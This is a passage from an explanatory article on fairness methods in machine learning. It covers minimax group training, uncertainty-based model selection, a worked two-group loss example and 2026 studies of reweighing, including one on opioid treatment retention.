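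The results also depend on what makes a group difficult. *Change is Hard* (2023) compared 20 methods on 12 datasets, using more than 10,000 trained models. The methods helped when the difficulty came from a misleading clue or a rare class, but not when a group was only rare. Waterbirds has a misleading clue, so success on it is weak evidence that a method will help a hospital with few records from group B.

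### A network that is unsure of the protected attribute

*Bias Reducing Multitask Learning on Mental Health Prediction* (Zanna, Sridhar and colleagues, 2022) uses epistemic uncertainty to choose a model rather than to weight cases. The network predicts anxiety in hospital workers from two hours of heart recordings, along with one protected attribute, such as age or ethnicity. The loss weights are fixed at 4.5 for anxiety and 0.5 for the protected attribute.

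They save the network's parameters every five training passes, which gives 20 candidates, and run each with Monte Carlo dropout. They keep the candidate whose uncertainty about the protected attribute most exceeds its uncertainty about anxiety. The idea is that a network with high uncertainty about a person's ethnicity cannot use it much to predict anxiety.

The chosen models had perfect fairness scores for all four attributes tested: they flagged equal shares of each group and had equal rates of both types of error. Accuracy fell from 57.5% to between 43% and 54%. For ethnicity, accuracy was 43.4% and the F1 score, averaged over the two classes, was 0.303. A model that labels everyone anxious would get exactly these scores if 43.4% of the test samples were positive, and its fairness scores would also be perfect. The F1 scores for the other attributes are too high to be explained this way,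 but finding no difference between groups on any measure is still surprising in a test set of about 230 samples. The results are therefore poor evidence that the selection rule removes bias while keeping predictions useful.

### Raising the weight of the worst-off group

Minimax group training aims to make the highest group loss as low as possible. It requires a group label for each training case but no uncertainty estimate. *Minimax Group Fairness* (Diana, Gill and colleagues, 2021) describes it as a game between a learner, which trains models, and a regulator, which sets each group's weight λ.

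1. Set each group's weight to its share of the records.
2. Train the model that minimises Σ λₖLₖ, where Lₖ is the average loss of group *k*.
3. Multiply each group's weight by exp(ηLₖ), where η controls the size of the change.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 many times. For each new case, pick one of the resulting models at random.

A group whose loss stays above the others' keeps gaining relative weight. Diana and colleagues prove that ln K/(2ε²) rounds are enough to get within ε of the lowest possible worst-group loss for K groups. For two groups and ε = 0.01, that is about 3,500 rounds, each of which trains a new model. The proof requires step 2 to find the best model in every round, which is realistic for linear regression but not for neural networks. GroupDRO similarly updates the group weights, but does so during a single training run.

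The method also has to measure each group's loss accurately. In Diana and colleagues' analysis, the size of the smallest group limits how well the worst group's training loss predicts its loss on new people. A hospital with six records from patients with sickle-cell disease cannot know whether the model's loss on them is the highest. *Group Distributionally Robust Machine Learning under Group Level Distributional Uncertainty* (2025) proposes minimising the worst group's loss over a range of data distributions close to each group's records, in case the records are unrepresentative.

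Minimax training minimizes the highest group error instead of equalizing errors across groups, and Diana and colleagues argue that this is an advantage. If a model has the same error *g* for every group, then no group can have an error above *g* under the minimax model, because its highest group error is as low as possible. Equalizing errors therefore never gives a group a lower error than minimax training does, and it may give some groups a higher one.

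In Seoul bicycle hire data grouped by season, moving from the minimax model to equal errors increased the errors for winter and autumn and reduced them for no season. The result on COMPAS was more extreme, with predictions getting worse for every group, even those that started with the most errors. Error rates ranged from about 0.295 to 0.325 under the minimax model and from 0.38 to 0.39 under the model with nearly equal errors. Both comparisons used the training data, so they show what each method can fit, not how it would perform on new cases.

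This argument applies to overall error or loss. For false positive rates alone, the minimax problem has a useless solution, since a classifier that never flags anyone has a false positive rate of zero in every group. Diana and colleagues therefore also minimise overall error while keeping each group's false positive rate below a limit. On COMPAS, the most accurate model had a false positive rate of about 0.37 in the worst group. Limiting the rate to 0.05 gave an overall error of 0.39, and limiting it to zero gave 0.44.

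### One prediction for two groups

A small example shows how far apart the rules can be. As in the earlier example, a network cannot tell groups A and B apart and has to give everyone the same probability of illness, *p*. The groups are the same size, but this time 60% of group A and 90% of group B are ill. Their average losses are

L(A) = −0.6 ln p − 0.4 ln(1 − p)

L(B) = −0.9 ln p − 0.1 ln(1 − p).

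The noise floor is 0.673 for group A (p = 0.6) and 0.325 for group B (p = 0.9). No single prediction can reach both floors. If group A has a share *s* of the total weight, the best single prediction is 0.9 − 0.3*s*.

| Rule | *p* | Group A's share of the weight | Loss, A | Loss, B | Excess loss, A | Excess loss, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inverse-loss weights | 0.81 | 31% | 0.785 | 0.358 | 0.112 | 0.033 |
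| Equal excess loss | 0.76 | 46% | 0.737 | 0.389 | 0.064 | 0.064 |
| Equal weights | 0.75 | 50% | 0.727 | 0.398 | 0.054 | 0.072 |
| Minimax loss | 0.60 | 100% | 0.673 | 0.551 | 0 | 0.226 |
| Equal loss | 0.50 | 133% | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0.020 | 0.368 |

Learned noise terms push the weights toward the inverse of each group's loss, which favours group B because its loss is lower. The lower weight for group A raises its loss, which lowers its weight further, until *p* settles at 0.81. Even if a developer knew each group's true noise floor and divided the group's loss by it, *p* would only fall to 0.80. The rule gives group A the worse fit because its patients are harder to predict, even though a different prediction would clearly help them.

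Minimax training favours group A for the same reason. With η = 1, the first update raises group A's share from 50% to 58% and lowers the next prediction from 0.75 to 0.73. Group A's loss is higher than group B's whenever the prediction is above 0.5, so group A's share keeps growing until the prediction reaches its own rate of 0.6. Compared with equal weights, this raises group B's loss by 0.154 and lowers group A's by only 0.054, because most of group A's loss is noise that training can't remove.

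In the last row, both groups do worse with equal losses than with the minimax prediction, which confirms Diana and colleagues' point. Reaching *p* = 0.5 would also require a weight of −33% for group B, which would reward the network for mistakes on that group's patients. Diana and colleagues note that algorithms that equalize errors often need negative weights, which can make it much harder to find the best model.

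Epistemic weights would leave the prediction at 0.75 if there were plenty of records. Separately trained networks would all predict that value, so σ would be zero for everyone, even though the prediction is wrong for both groups.

An ordinary network would predict 0.75 and classify everyone as ill, so it would get every healthy person wrong. UMIX would therefore give healthy people more weight. With η = 1 and no blending, they would count double, and the new prediction would be 0.60. This matches the minimax prediction only by coincidence, because the weights depend on which labels the network got wrong, not on who belongs to group A. With η = 3, the prediction would be 0.43, and the network would classify everyone as healthy although three-quarters of them are ill.

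Equalising the excess loss seems the fairest of these rules, because both groups then have the same avoidable loss. But it requires knowing each group's noise floor, and a network that cannot tell the groups apart would estimate the same noise for both. Minimising the larger excess loss would then be the same as minimising the larger loss, and *p* would fall from 0.76 to 0.60. A developer would need separate evidence about each group, such as Chen and colleagues' learning curves.

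The choice of rule also may not affect any decision. At the usual threshold of 0.5, the minimax prediction of 0.60 and the equal-weight prediction of 0.81 both flag everyone, so both groups have the same true and false positive rates under either rule. At a threshold of 0.7, the equal-weight prediction still flags everyone, but the minimax prediction flags nobody. If the network could use group membership as a feature, it would predict 0.6 for group A and 0.9 for group B under any positive group weights.

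A developer can also learn the weights during training. *LiLAW* (2025) uses three learned parameters to weight easy, moderate and hard cases. After each training batch, it adjusts the parameters to lower the loss on a batch of validation cases. Its developers report that the validation labels need not be clean. Like Ren and colleagues' method, it depends on what the developer measures on those cases. In the example, the lowest average validation loss is at 0.75 and the lowest worst-group loss is at 0.60, so the developer still has to decide which group the weights should favour.

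### Simple reweighing in 2026

Two studies from late 2026 examine the older scheme that sets weights by counting how often each combination of group and label occurs. In the example, this scheme would change nothing for a network that has no information about the group. If the network has that information, the scheme would replace the correct predictions of 0.6 and 0.9 with 0.75 for both groups, because it trains the network as if illness and group were unrelated.

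In their November simulations, Ionescu and colleagues found that the scheme lowered the share of people flagged in every group with the higher rate of illness. The drop was largest when the group was small.

| Size of the group with more illness | Share flagged, before and after | Rise in miss rate (points) | Shift in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% of the data | 12.6% → 11.1% | 6.1 | −0.26 |
| 50% | 12.6% → 11.7% or 8.5% → 7.5% | 3.6 or 5.3 | −0.16 or −0.18 |
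| 80% | 8.5% → 8.1% | 2.0 | −0.07 |

The last column explains the pattern. The log-odds of a probability *p* are ln(p/(1 − p)), and in a logistic regression that includes the group as a feature, the scheme shifts each group's predictions by

log-odds of the overall rate − log-odds of the group's rate.

The largest group mostly determines the overall rate, so its own rate is close to the overall one and its predictions barely change. A small group's rate can be far from the overall rate, so its predictions change more. For the same reason, a small group gains the most when it has less illness than the rest, and in that case its miss rate fell by 11.2 points.

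The results were similar for six kinds of classifier, including a small neural network. The miss rate of a small group with more illness rose by 3.9 to 6.2 points. One decision tree had almost no gap in miss rates before weighting, but a gap of 4.3 points against the group with more illness afterward. Ionescu and colleagues add that if doctors had overlooked many cases in a group, its recorded illness rate would be too low, and raising the predictions for that group could correct part of the error.

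Wang, Vivas-Valencia and colleagues (2026) used real records in the second study, *Toward Fairness in Machine Learning Models for Predicting Treatment Retention*. They trained four types of model to predict which patients would drop out early, using 366,825 episodes of outpatient treatment for opioid addiction in the United States. The table gives the gaps in false positive rates, in percentage points, before and after reweighing.

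| | Black and white patients | Older and younger patients |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 29.7 → 1.4 | 10.8 → 2.6 |
| Random forest | 25.3 → 4.5 | 8.7 → 0.4 |
| Gradient boosting | 26.8 → 3.2 | 5.3 → 7.5 |
| Neural network | 28.3 → 4.3 | 4.4 → 7.4 |

Reweighing closed most of the racial gap in all four models but widened the age gap in two of them, including the neural network. It also narrowed most of the gaps when the models predicted which patients would stay more than 180 days.

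The racial gap is strikingly large given that the recorded dropout rates were not very different, at 60% for Black patients and 53% for white patients. The models were also weak. Given one patient who dropped out and one who didn't, the best model assigned the higher risk to the one who dropped out only 69% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Many predictions were therefore probably close to the threshold, so a small difference in predicted risk could change many decisions. By the formula for logistic regression, reweighing lowers Black patients' log-odds by about 0.25, which reduces a predicted risk near 50% by roughly 6 percentage points.

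Lowering a group's predicted risk reduces correct warnings along with false ones. Before reweighing, the models also detected more of the Black patients who dropped out, by 22 to 25 percentage points. If a warning leads to a phone call and help with transport, fewer warnings could mean less support for patients who need it. Wang and colleagues report that the improvements often came with higher error rates for at least one group.

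They also tried choosing a separate threshold for each group after training. This gave the smallest racial gaps in false positive rates for three of the models, at 0.6 to 3.1 points, but left a gap of 19.9 points for the neural network. In some cases both groups' false positive rates rose while the gap between them shrank, much as the error rates had in Diana and colleagues' test on COMPAS.
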